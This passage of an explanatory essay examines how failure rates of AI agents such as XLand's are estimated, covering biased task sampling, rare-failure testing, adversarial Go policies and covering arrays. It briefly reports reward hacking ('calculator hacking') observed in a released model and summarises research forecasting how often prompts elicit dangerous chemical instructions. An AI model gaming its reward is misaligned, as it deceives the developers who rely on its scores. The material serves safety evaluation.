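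The evidence on whether the agent can use objects as ramps is mixed. Stooke and colleagues describe an episode in which an agent threw objects around until a slab landed against a higher floor, froze the slab in place and walked up it. But the agent never earned a reward in one of their hand-made tasks, where it has to use objects to reach a higher floor. One success and one failure, possibly in slightly different tasks, are not enough to say how often the agent can do this.

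*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* also tests its agent on both generated and hand-made tasks. The generated tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, while the hand-made ones cover situations that people find intuitive. In one hand-made task, "Spacer Tool", the player must use one object to move another. Humans could solve it and the agent couldn't. XLand 2.0's generator hardly ever makes tasks that require this, so failing all of them would barely change the agent's score on generated tasks.

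### A training distribution that moves

Scores from training are harder still to interpret, because the distribution of training tasks changes with the agent. In the first XLand, a program proposed tasks and accepted one for training only if it met three conditions:

1. The agent rarely got a high score on it.
2. The agent usually did better than a player that acted at random.
3. The random player did badly.

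As the agent improved, different tasks met these conditions. From the third generation onwards, the accepted tasks had stronger co-players, more competitive games and fewer options. The agent also had to change more predicates before it could earn a reward. These trends followed from which tasks the agent had already mastered, and nobody programmed them.

An agent can therefore improve a great deal while its training score stays the same. The procedure that made XLand's test worlds is an example. An agent in training had to find a yellow object, and the procedure accepted a new world only if the agent succeeded in at least one but fewer than half of 100 episodes. So the agent failed more than half of those episodes in every newly accepted world, however skilled it was.

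DeepMind then drew test worlds evenly from all stages of this process, so the mix of easy and hard worlds in the test set partly reflects how quickly one agent learned to find a yellow object.

Filtering tasks improves training. When Stooke and colleagues turned filtering off, the agents' 10th-percentile score was about 65% lower. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* also found that two kinds of filtering clearly beat uniform sampling, which it attributes to most random tasks being too hard or too easy to learn from. Sampling tasks uniformly is therefore a poor choice for training, but this doesn't determine how to weight tasks in a test.

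Because of the same shift, the 3.4 million tasks that each final agent trained on are not a random sample of XLand, or even of the tasks that the generator proposed. We therefore can't use the agent's failure rate on them to estimate its failure rate on either.

### Meng's identity

So far we have looked at samples drawn with known weights or filtered by a program. Often a tester just picks tasks that seem sensible. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of any sample, random or not. If we want the failure rate with equal weight on all N tasks, the error of the measured rate is

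ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the sampling fraction, n/N, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome over all N tasks, which is √(p(1 − p)) if the agent fails a fraction p of them. The last term, ρ, is the correlation over all N tasks between whether the tester chose a task and whether the agent fails it. The formula holds however the tester chose the tasks, because it only rewrites the difference between two averages.

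Take the small toy generator, with a million tasks, and suppose the agent fails 10% of them, so that σ = 0.3. A tester chooses 1,000 tasks, which makes f = 0.001, and happens to favour tasks that the agent passes, with ρ = −0.005. The error is

−0.005 × 31.6 × 0.3 = −0.047

so the tester measures a failure rate of 5.3% instead of 10%. This error of 4.7 points is as large as the standard error of a random sample of only 40 tasks. In general, a chosen sample is worth about f/((1 − f)ρ²) random draws, a formula that *Missing data as data* applies to medical testing data.

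A correlation of 0.005 is large for a sample from a million tasks. Under random sampling, the typical size of ρ is 1/√(N − 1), which is 0.001 here. Substituting this into Meng's formula gives the usual standard error, where N appears only in the finite-population correction. Our tester's correlation is five times larger, so a random sample about 1/25 the size would be just as accurate.

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. He estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part in a large survey and saying one would vote for Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, are as accurate as answers from a random sample of about 400.

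*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of vaccination in India with official records. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, was off by 37 percentage points on average, while a designed survey of about 2,700 was off by 14. Researchers could calculate ρ in both the election and the vaccination case only because they had the true figure from another source, so a tester who has run only the chosen tasks can't calculate it.

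### Holding the correlation fixed

Meng's formula contains the sampling fraction, so the error grows with N if ρ stays the same. Meng calls this the Law of Large Populations. It seems to support the counting argument, but ρ cannot stay at −0.005 as N increases to XLand's 4 × 10⁵⁰, because the formula would then give an error of about 10²¹ for a failure rate that has to be between 0 and 1.

This is impossible, so ρ can't stay the same. At worst, a tester picks only tasks that the agent passes and measures a failure rate of 0, which is an error of −p. Putting this into the formula shows that ρ can't be more negative than

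−√(p/(1 − p)) × √(f/(1 − f))

In the other direction, the agent fails every chosen task, and the limit has (1 − p)/p in place of p/(1 − p). Both limits shrink with the square root of the sampling fraction.

A better way to compare task spaces of different sizes is to keep the tester's habits the same. Suppose the tester is half as likely to choose a task if the agent would fail it, perhaps because the hard tasks look odd or badly made. With a true failure rate of 10%, the expected rate in the chosen set is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.9), or 5.3%. With 1,000 chosen tasks, we get:

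| Task space | f | ρ | Most negative possible ρ | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small toy | 10⁻³ | −0.005 | −0.011 | 5.3% |
| Large toy | 10⁻¹⁰ | −1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | −3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3% |
| XLand | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | −2.5 × 10⁻²⁵ | −5.3 × 10⁻²⁵ | 5.3% |

In every row, the sample is about as informative as 40 random tasks. Choosing 100,000 tasks in the same way wouldn't help, because the error comes from the tester's preference, not chance.

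Survey researchers have made a related criticism. *Big data, big problems* (2021) points out that Meng's correlation can rise without any increase in sampling bias, and that the framework leaves out errors from sources other than sampling. In an agent test, a scoring program that marks failures as passes would be one such source.

The hypothetical agent fails 20%, 10% and 5% of goals with one, two and three options. Its failure rate is 11.7% on a test set with equal numbers of each kind of goal, but 5.1% when every goal has equal weight. By the formula, using the first rate to estimate the second is only about as accurate as testing 11 random goals, however many tasks the test set contains.

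In this case the tester can correct the error because the weights are known, which they would not be if the tester had picked tasks by instinct. The tester multiplies the failure rate for each number of options by that number's share of all goals, then adds the results. This gives the right answer if the tested goals are typical of their group. However, nearly all the weight goes to three-option goals, which make up only a third of the test set, so the estimate from 1,678 pairs is about as precise as one from 570 random pairs.

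## Rare failures and tasks chosen by an opponent

The failure rates so far have been high enough to measure with a few thousand tests. If a single failure could be a disaster, the agent has to fail far less often, and it takes many more tests to confirm that it does. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p tests without a failure. At the speed of XLand's training runs, about 55 episodes a second, the tests would take this long:

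| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 54 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 15 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1.7 years |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 1,700 years |

The number of tasks, N, does not appear in this calculation. It matters only when it is small enough that every task can be tested. The small toy generator has a million tasks, and trying each one once takes five hours in total, so there is no reason to run three million random ones instead.

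An agent that only just meets the target will probably not pass. If its true failure rate is a third of p, it passes all 3/p tests only 37% of the time. At a tenth of p, this rises to 74%. To have a reasonably good chance of passing, the agent needs a true failure rate no higher than a tenth of the rate the test can show.

### Shares, counts and uses

After a run with no failures on 11,746 random XLand tasks, the upper limit of 0.026% on the failure rate still allows about 10⁴⁷ failing tasks. The two figures describe the same result, although the number of tasks sounds more alarming than the percentage.

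Neither figure measures how much harm the agent might do, because that depends on how often people use it. Suppose that each use is a random draw from the test distribution and that the failure rate is at the limit. The chance of at least one failure in 100 uses is then 2.5%, and in a billion uses we should expect about 255,000 failures. If we decide that XLand's 200 predicates exclude negations, N and the number of tasks the agent may fail both grow by a factor of about half a million, but the expected number of failures in a billion uses stays the same.

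People may also use an agent for the same task repeatedly. If all billion uses are for one randomly drawn task, and the agent always gets the same result on it, there is a 99.97% chance of no failures and a 0.026% chance of a billion failures. The expected number of failures is the same as before.

If even one failure is unacceptable, the tests have to outnumber the uses. Suppose people will use the agent U times, and a tester wants 95% confidence that the chance of any failure in those uses is below 5%. The failure rate then has to be below about 0.051/U, and showing this takes about 58 × U tests without a failure. For a billion uses, that is 58 billion tests, or 33 years at XLand's speed. Similarly, suppose a Bayesian initially considers every failure rate equally likely. After a billion tests without a failure, they would see only an even chance of getting through the next billion uses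 without one.

### Ultra-reliable software

Aviation engineers encountered this limit long before XLand. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered software for uses such as flight control, where the probability of failure must be around 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours.

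If a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure is ten billion hours. A tester running one copy should expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the expected wait is 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies. Even after that wait, one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

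They also expressed the target per input. A system that takes ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in ten hours, so to meet the target, its probability of failing on each one can be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. This calculation doesn't involve the number of possible inputs, just as N is absent from the table above.

Testing faster than real time helps if the system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But a flight controller needs about ten inputs every second, and somebody also has to check each answer. XLand has an advantage because it runs 55 two-minute episodes a second, about 6,700 times real time, but ten billion hours of play would still take about 170 years.

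Developers also hoped to save time by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of these rates and found that the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Across all six programs in the experiment, the corresponding times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

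*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Forecasting from near misses

These calculations use only whether each test passed or failed, so a near miss counts the same as an easy success. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses to predict failures that haven't happened yet.

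A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. It might refuse a harmful request a hundred times and still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying on the next attempt. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. A tester can calculate the chance of a specific answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, without having to see the model produce that answer.

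The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p for each of the m test prompts.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
4. Extend the line to predict the highest score among n prompts, where n is much larger than m.

On such a line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the riskiest prompt in 100 has a failure probability of e⁻¹⁶ (one in nine million) and the riskiest in 1,000 has a failure probability of e⁻⁸ (one in 3,000), the exponent has halved, so we predict e⁻⁴ (1.8%) for the riskiest in 10,000 and e⁻² (14%) for the riskiest in 100,000. A tester who had run 1,000 prompts once each would probably have seen no failures.

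In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast whether prompts would get each of four models to explain how to make any of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to predict the highest probability that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 others would elicit the explanation. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000.

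The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same predictions, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The line underestimated 34% of the time and the bell curve 72% of the time, and an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is.

Jones and colleagues also predicted the share of prompts above a chosen level of risk when that share was smaller than one in m. The rule of three gives only an upper limit on this share. Their predictions were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the bell curve.

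The method avoids the 3/p requirement by assuming that the line continues. Jones and colleagues tested it on deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test set, with prompts from the same distribution. They did not study users who change their prompts in response to the model.

Later tests have been less favourable. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the risk for the worst prompt in all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

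This is bound to happen if the test set contains none of the riskiest kind of task. Schwarzer and Niekum built a gridworld, a simple maze-like environment for a reinforcement-learning agent, where about 0.15% of layouts contain many traps. A random test set of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 has a 94% chance of including at least one. We can learn little about how the agent behaves on these layouts from its scores on the others, so extending the line doesn't help.

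The error also isn't always in the same direction. Schwarzer and Niekum tried a similar offensive-word score with deployments ten times the size of the test set. The forecast was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't fix the method by adding a standard safety margin.

They propose to train the agent until the forecast becomes accurate. In the gridworld, this reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for higher reward reduced it by a factor of 15. When they also applied a statistical correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 for the proposed training and 26 for ordinary training.

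OpenAI has compared predicted failure rates with those it observed after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took random conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. This method samples at random from a distribution close to that of conversations after release, and does not extrapolate to rarer events.

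Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behave. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Running more tests wouldn't have corrected the errors these differences caused. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall, though the simulation was usually better where a rate had changed substantially.

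Williams and colleagues set 0.003% as the lowest rate at which they expected to detect a new kind of bad behaviour. That is roughly the limit the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations. A behaviour at that rate would still occur 30,000 times in a billion replies.

### Searching for failures

A tester can also run more tests where failures seem likely. Suppose that 1% of tasks involve a narrow ledge, and that the agent fails one in 1,000 of these and no other tasks. Its overall failure rate is then one in 100,000, so it takes about a million random tests to see ten failures.

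Now suppose that the tester draws half of the tests from the ledge tasks. With 20,000 tests, we should expect ten failures. Ledge tasks are 50 times as common in the test as in the original distribution, so each failure counts as 1/50 of a failure. This gives 0.2 failures in 20,000 tests, or one in 100,000, which is the correct rate. Sampling from the original distribution would take a million tests to produce ten failures on average. Statisticians call this reweighting method importance sampling. Its estimate is unbiased as long as every task on which the agent might fail has some chance of selection.

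The tester first has to know which situations cause failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) proposed learning this from related agents that are less robust and fail more often. The researchers tested the method with a simulated humanoid and simulated driving, and warned that random testing could miss failures entirely. Their search found failures and estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster, in minutes to hours instead of days. The method presumably works less well if the stronger agent fails in different situations from the weaker ones.

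More recently, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applied importance sampling to a language model's answers to a single prompt. The researchers steer the model towards harmful answers and then correct for the steering. The 3/p requirement therefore applies to plain random testing, and a tester who has a good idea of where to look can need far fewer tests. Schwarzer and Niekum caution that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even during a test.

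Some searches look only for the worst case and don't weight the results. Jones and colleagues note that such a search may find a failure so rare that no user would ever encounter it, and may also miss common failures because it looked at the wrong kind of input or got stuck.

### When an opponent chooses the task

A failure that no ordinary user would encounter can still matter if somebody is looking for it. Suppose an agent has passed 11,746 random tests, and its true failure rate is at the limit of 0.026%. An opponent who tries random tasks has an even chance of finding a failure within about 2,700 attempts, and can then use it every time. The failure rate under the test distribution is still 0.026%, but the rate on the tasks the agent actually faces may be close to 100%.

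A large N gives some protection against an opponent. If the agent fails on only one of XLand's 4 × 10⁵⁰ tasks, an opponent who searches at random is no more likely to find it than the tester was. The agent is vulnerable when an opponent can find failures without trying every task, for example by using near misses to decide what to change next. A random sample with no failures limits how common failures are likely to be, but it doesn't measure how easily an opponent could find them.

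Computer Go provides a real example. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes adversaries, programs that researchers trained specifically to beat KataGo. The strongest adversary exploited a weakness involving ring-shaped groups of stones, and it could win even when KataGo's search made up to ten million visits to possible positions before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

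Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, so there are at most 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², arrangements. KataGo can have trained on only a negligible fraction of these. That training made it superhuman against ordinary opponents but did not protect it from the adversary. The fraction was the same in both cases, so nobody could have used it to predict either result.

KataGo's developers responded by adding games against adversaries to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the researchers retrained their adversary against a defended version from December 2023, and it won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from that adversary and another one to the training data. The researchers retrained their adversary again, and it won 56% of games against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo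 used 65,536 visits per move.

The adversaries won less often against the defended systems than the original had against an undefended KataGo, and the researchers think the training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But as of 2024 the training had not removed the weakness. The new attacks used different shapes inside the ring, but these differences hardly affect the best way to play, and a human can easily deal with all of the shapes.

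In XLand's terms, the adversary is a co-player, and co-players are the hardest part of a task to count. Even a very simple policy, such as "turn left with probability x, otherwise turn right", has infinitely many versions, because x can be any number from 0 to 1. Any finite set of co-players, whether seven or seven million, is therefore a zero fraction of the possible ones. The fraction doesn't help decide which co-players to test against, or how many.

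How the tester obtained the co-players matters much more. None of DeepMind's seven test co-players had trained to exploit the final agent, so the agent could score well against them and still have a weakness like KataGo's. A more direct check is to train a new co-player against the finished agent and see whether it wins. If it doesn't, that is some evidence against such a weakness, but a better search might still find a co-player that wins.

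The Go results also show how an opponent can change the distribution of future tasks. A random sample of ordinary games would probably have included very few ring attacks. Once the attack was public and a person could carry it out, the failure rate in ordinary games no longer reliably predicted the chance of failure in the next game.

### Averages, percentiles and the worst case

If an opponent chooses the task, the relevant score is the agent's worst. If that score is high, the average is also high, however we weight the tasks. But the worst score can't measure progress if even one task is impossible, so Stooke and colleagues use percentiles.

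They first divide each score by their estimate of the best achievable score on that task, because even the best player can earn far less reward in some XLand tasks than in others. Without this step, an average would mostly reflect the tasks that offer large rewards.

They then describe each agent by 51 numbers, its scores at every percentile from 0 (the worst case) to 50 (the median). One agent counts as better than another only if it is at least as good at every percentile and better at one or more. They leave out the percentiles above 50, so an agent that excels at fewer than half of the games and scores nothing in the rest gets no credit.

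Suppose agent A scores 0.9 in 95 of 100 games and 0 in the other five, while agent B scores 0.8 in all 100. A has the higher average, 0.855 against 0.8, but B has the higher worst score. Neither is better by DeepMind's rule, because B is ahead at the lowest percentiles and A is ahead at the rest. Adding one impossible game would make both worst scores 0 but hardly change the other percentiles.

DeepMind's measure includes a worst case. Its formula averages an agent's score for a goal over worlds, using the mix of co-players and their goals that gives the lowest result. The percentiles describe how these scores vary between games. But the co-players come from a limited population of trained agents, so this is the worst case only among opponents that DeepMind already had.

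Percentiles are also too coarse to reveal rare failures. An agent that fails one game in 10,000 can have the same scores from the 1st percentile to the 50th as one that never fails. The 0th percentile would differ only if the test set contained a game the agent fails.

By the same reasoning as the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that an agent would score lower than its worst result in n random tests on no more than about 3/n of tasks. For 11,746 tests, that means the agent may do worse on up to 0.026% of tasks, and an opponent would try to choose one of those.

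## Failures that depend on only a few parts of a task

The interaction order of a failure is the number of task parts that must occur together for it to appear. If an agent fails whenever its goal is to hold a pyramid, whatever the layout and whoever the co-player is, the failure has order 1. If it fails only when that goal comes up in one particular layout, the order is 2. If the failure also requires one particular co-player, the order is 3.

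The table gives the chance that 1,000 random tests include each kind of failure at least once. The small toy generator has 100 goals, 100 layouts and 100 co-players, and the large one has a billion co-players.

| What triggers the failure | Order | Small toy | Large toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | 1 | 99.996% | 99.996% |
| One goal in one layout | 2 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| One goal in one layout with one co-player | 3 | 0.1% | One in ten billion |

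The chances within each column differ so much because a failure's share of the task space depends only on the parts that trigger it. The sampling fraction can't explain the difference, since it is the same for all three failures. A failure that needs one particular goal out of 100 and one particular layout out of 100 occurs in one task in 10,000, however many co-players there are. The total number of tasks affects a failure's share only if the failure involves every part.

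A billion co-players make it harder to find failures that involve a co-player. If the agent fails against just one of them, the failure has order 1, but 1,000 random tests in the large toy have only a one in a million chance of including that co-player.

Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2013) point out that any test set covers some share of the combinations of each size, even if nobody designed it to. In the small toy, 1,000 random tests include nearly all of the 300 single parts, about 9.5% of the 30,000 pairs and 0.1% of the million triples. The sampling fraction gives only the share of triples.

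### Covering arrays

A tester can do better than random choice by arranging the tests as a covering array. A covering array of strength t is a test set that contains, for every choice of t parts, every combination of their values at least once.

In the small toy, a Latin square gives a covering array of strength 2. We number the goals, the layouts and the co-players each from 0 to 99 and run every goal in every layout. For each test, we add the numbers of the goal and the layout, subtract 100 if the sum is 100 or more, and use the co-player with the resulting number. For example, goal 60 in layout 70 gets co-player 30.

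This takes 10,000 tests. Each goal appears with each co-player in exactly one test, because only one layout gives the right sum. For the same reason, each layout appears with each co-player in exactly one test. The tests therefore cover all 30,000 pairs. No smaller set could do this, because there are 10,000 goal-layout pairs and each test contains only one.

If the agent fails on one particular pair, the Latin square finds the failure with certainty. The same number of random tests finds it 63% of the time and misses about 11,000 of the 30,000 pairs. We would need about 133,000 random tests for a 95% chance of covering every pair. But for failures of order 3, the Latin square is hardly any better than random testing, because it contains only 1% of the triples and 10,000 random tests contain almost as many.

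The guarantee also holds only if the agent fails every time the pair comes up. If it fails only one time in ten, the Latin square has a 10% chance of revealing the failure, and 10,000 random tests have a 9.5% chance. Raising the chance to 95% would take 29 runs of each pair, or 290,000 tests. XLand's agents choose their actions with some randomness, so a tester can't assume that one run per pair is enough.

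In the large toy, covering every pair takes at least 10¹¹ tests, because each of the 100 goals has to be tested with each of the billion co-players. Running that many tests at XLand's speed would take about 57 years. A tester could sort the co-players into a few types, but would then have to know which ones the agent treats alike.

The Latin square is also an orthogonal array, in which every combination appears equally often. Such an array doesn't exist for every set of parts, according to a tutorial from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019). A covering array always exists and never needs more tests than an orthogonal array. In one example from NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a program has to run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. These make 72 possible platforms, but 10 tests are enough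 to cover every pair.

### Why extra parts add few tests

The savings are much greater when a task has many parts. According to NIST's guide, the number of tests is proportional to vᵗ × log k, where k is the number of parts and v is the number of values each can take.

To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose each task has k yes-or-no settings and we want to cover every combination of three. A random test misses a particular combination, such as "settings 1, 2 and 3 are all on", with probability 7/8. There are 8 × C(k, 3) combinations, so the expected number that n random tests miss is

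8 × C(k, 3) × (7/8)ⁿ

If this average is below 1, some set of n tests must miss nothing, because otherwise every set would miss at least one and the average would be at least 1. Doubling k makes C(k, 3) about eight times larger. Sixteen more tests make up for this, because (7/8)¹⁶ is a little less than 1/8.

| Yes-or-no settings | Possible tasks | Tests sufficient to cover every triple |
|---|---|---|
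| 10 | 1,024 | 52 |
| 20 | About a million | 69 |
| 40 | About a trillion | 85 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the sampling fraction falls from 5% to less than one in ten billion, but the tests still cover every triple. A good algorithm covers them with even fewer tests. NIST's guide shows an array of 13 tests for 10 settings.

The number of tests needed grows much faster with the number of values per part than with the number of parts, because the number of values appears in the formula as vᵗ. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) give the example of a device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values, which makes 10²⁰ possible combinations. One tool can cover every pair of values in 180 tests, but they estimate that covering every combination of four values would take about 20,000.

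### How many conditions trigger a software failure

Covering arrays are useful only if most failures have a low order. For ordinary software, engineers can check this by reading error reports and working out which conditions triggered each failure.

Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large data system that NASA was developing. One condition was enough to trigger 67% of the failures, one or two were enough for 93%, and three or fewer were enough for 98%. They compared these results with earlier studies:

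- An examination of 15 years of recalls of medical devices found 109 software failures with enough detail to analyse. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of them, and the most complex needed four conditions.
- In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.
- For the Remote Agent, a program that planned a NASA spacecraft's operations without human help, testing all pairs of input values found more than 80% of the bugs in two categories of planning error. It found only about half of the bugs in the program's engine and interfaces.

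Even some famous disasters had a simple trigger. The Ariane 5 rocket failed because of a single condition, a horizontal velocity higher than Ariane 4's.

The way people write programs may partly explain this. NIST's guide gives an example in which the faulty code runs only if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. To create a failure of order 6 this way, a programmer would have to make a mistake in code that runs only when six such conditions hold.

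NIST has continued this work, and its *Our Research Program* reports that no failure in thousands of failure reports involved more than six interacting factors. But testing only pairs of factors often isn't enough. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites investigations in which pairwise tests could identify between 50% and 97% of the faults.

Error reports are biased evidence of how many settings failures depend on, because people can report only the failures they encounter. Suppose a failure needs ten particular settings, each independently present in one use out of ten. It will appear about once in ten billion uses, so the software could contain many such failures without anyone reporting one. We would therefore expect most reported failures to depend on only a few settings, regardless of how many failures depend on more.

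Comparisons with exhaustive testing avoid this problem, but they are possible only for systems small enough to test exhaustively. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, multiple studies found that covering all combinations of four to six factors detected every fault that exhaustive testing did. NIST adds that there is still no guarantee of finding every defect. An earlier NIST summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, called the data on failures "certainly not conclusive".

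Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. This is a serious limitation for agents, because an XLand episode has 900 timesteps and an early mistake can change everything that follows.

### From programs to neural networks

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) adapts these methods to machine learning. It treats each dimension of a model's input and output as a separate part and divides continuous values into a limited number of ranges. A tester can then list the combinations that occur in one dataset but not in another, such as those that users will encounter but that are missing from the training data.

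The evidence that this helps is mixed. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites work in which a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) mentions criticism of the uses of coverage in deep learning.

A neural network usually has no written conditions like "pressure below 10", so the explanation for low orders in ordinary software doesn't apply to it. The order of a failure also depends on how we describe the task. Suppose an agent gets lost whenever the route to its goal is longer than 20 tiles. This failure depends on dozens of parts if the parts are individual tiles, but it has order 1 if route length is one of the parts.

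The same is true of images. An object takes up many pixels, so a failure it triggers would have a very high order if we treated each pixel as a part. KataGo's weakness to ring-shaped groups also depends on many points of the board at once, so covering every combination of six points wouldn't guarantee finding it.

### Covering XLand's predicates

In XLand, the predicates are convenient parts to use because there are only 212 of them. It also makes sense to look at combinations of predicates within an option, where all of them must be true together, rather than across a whole goal. Stooke and colleagues prove that adding an option never lowers the best achievable score, because a perfect player can ignore it. Adding a predicate to an option never raises the best score and can make the option much harder.

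We can calculate how many games it would take to cover every combination, using DeepMind's limits of six different predicates per game, three options per goal and three predicates per option. These are our own calculations for two-player games:

- There are 212 × 211/2 = 22,366 pairs of predicates. Six predicates form 15 pairs, so we need at least 22,366/15, or about 1,500 games.
- Each predicate in a pair can be plain or negated, which makes 89,464 pairs. A game has six options with three pairs in each, so it covers at most 18, and we need about 5,000 games.
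- There are about 12.5 million triples if we include negations. Each option contains one triple, so a game covers at most six and we need about 2.1 million games.

An agent sees only its own goal, so a tester may want every combination to appear there. This raises the totals:

| Combinations to cover | Games needed, counting both players' goals | Games needed, counting only the agent's goal |
|---|---|---|
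| Pairs, ignoring negations | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Pairs, including negations | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Triples, including negations | 2.1 million | 4.2 million |

These are lower bounds, since they assume that no game repeats a combination covered by another. Some combinations may also be impossible to satisfy. Still, these numbers are far smaller than the published lower bound of 10³⁴ games. Running one episode of each of 4.2 million games would take about 21 hours at 55 episodes a second.

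DeepMind's test set has 1,678 world-game pairs. Even if each had a different two-player game with as many options and predicates as the limits allow, the set could cover at most 34% of the predicate pairs with negations and 0.08% of the triples. The true shares must be lower, because DeepMind included equal numbers of games of each complexity, and a game with one predicate per option contains no predicate pairs.

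Testing only pairs could miss difficulties. In one of Stooke and colleagues' examples, the agent has to put a black cube near a purple cube and a yellow cube near the purple cube, without the black and yellow cubes being near each other. Any two of these conditions are easy to satisfy. If we drop the last one, the agent can push all three cubes together. If we drop either of the others, it can put two cubes together and leave the third far away. But to satisfy all three, the agent has to arrange the cubes in a line with the purple one in the middle.

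An agent that can only push cubes together or keep them apart would therefore pass every test with two of the conditions and fail the test with all three. DeepMind's agent first brought the cubes together, but then kept rearranging them until it found an arrangement that solved the task, after about 50 seconds.

The calculations also leave out the world and the co-player. If a failure requires a particular pair of predicates and a particular one of the 2.5 × 10¹⁵ landscapes, no feasible array can guarantee finding it. Before an array could cover landscapes, we would have to describe them by a few features that matter to the agent, such as route length or the number of ramps.

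### The tasks where XLand's agent scored nothing

Stooke and colleagues traced the 5% or so of test tasks where the final XLand agent never earned a reward to four causes:

| Cause | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| The agent has to put its opponent on a particular floor | One predicate |
| The agent has to make its co-player hold an object | One predicate |
| The agent has to get its co-player onto a floor through a combination of predicates (a single task) | Two predicates |
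| A rare physics bug put the object the agent needed out of reach (a single task) | The starting state of one world |

Apart from the two single tasks, the zero scores all came from goals that require a single predicate about what the co-player holds or which floor it stands on. A tester could have found both causes with 424 goals, each a single predicate or its negation. Finding the task with two predicates would have required testing pairs, and an array of predicates can't be relied on to reveal a physics bug.

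This is weaker evidence for the pattern seen in ordinary software than it first appears. Even humans could not solve these tasks, so the failures reflect the games and the co-players rather than what the agent failed to learn. The list also leaves out any task where the agent earned a single timestep of reward by accident, even if the agent handles complicated combinations badly.

Scores on more complicated goals are slightly better evidence. Stooke and colleagues found that the agent's normalised score tended to be higher in games with many predicates. If the agent had trouble combining predicates, we might expect the opposite. However, this score compares the agent with other trained agents, which may have found the complicated games even harder.

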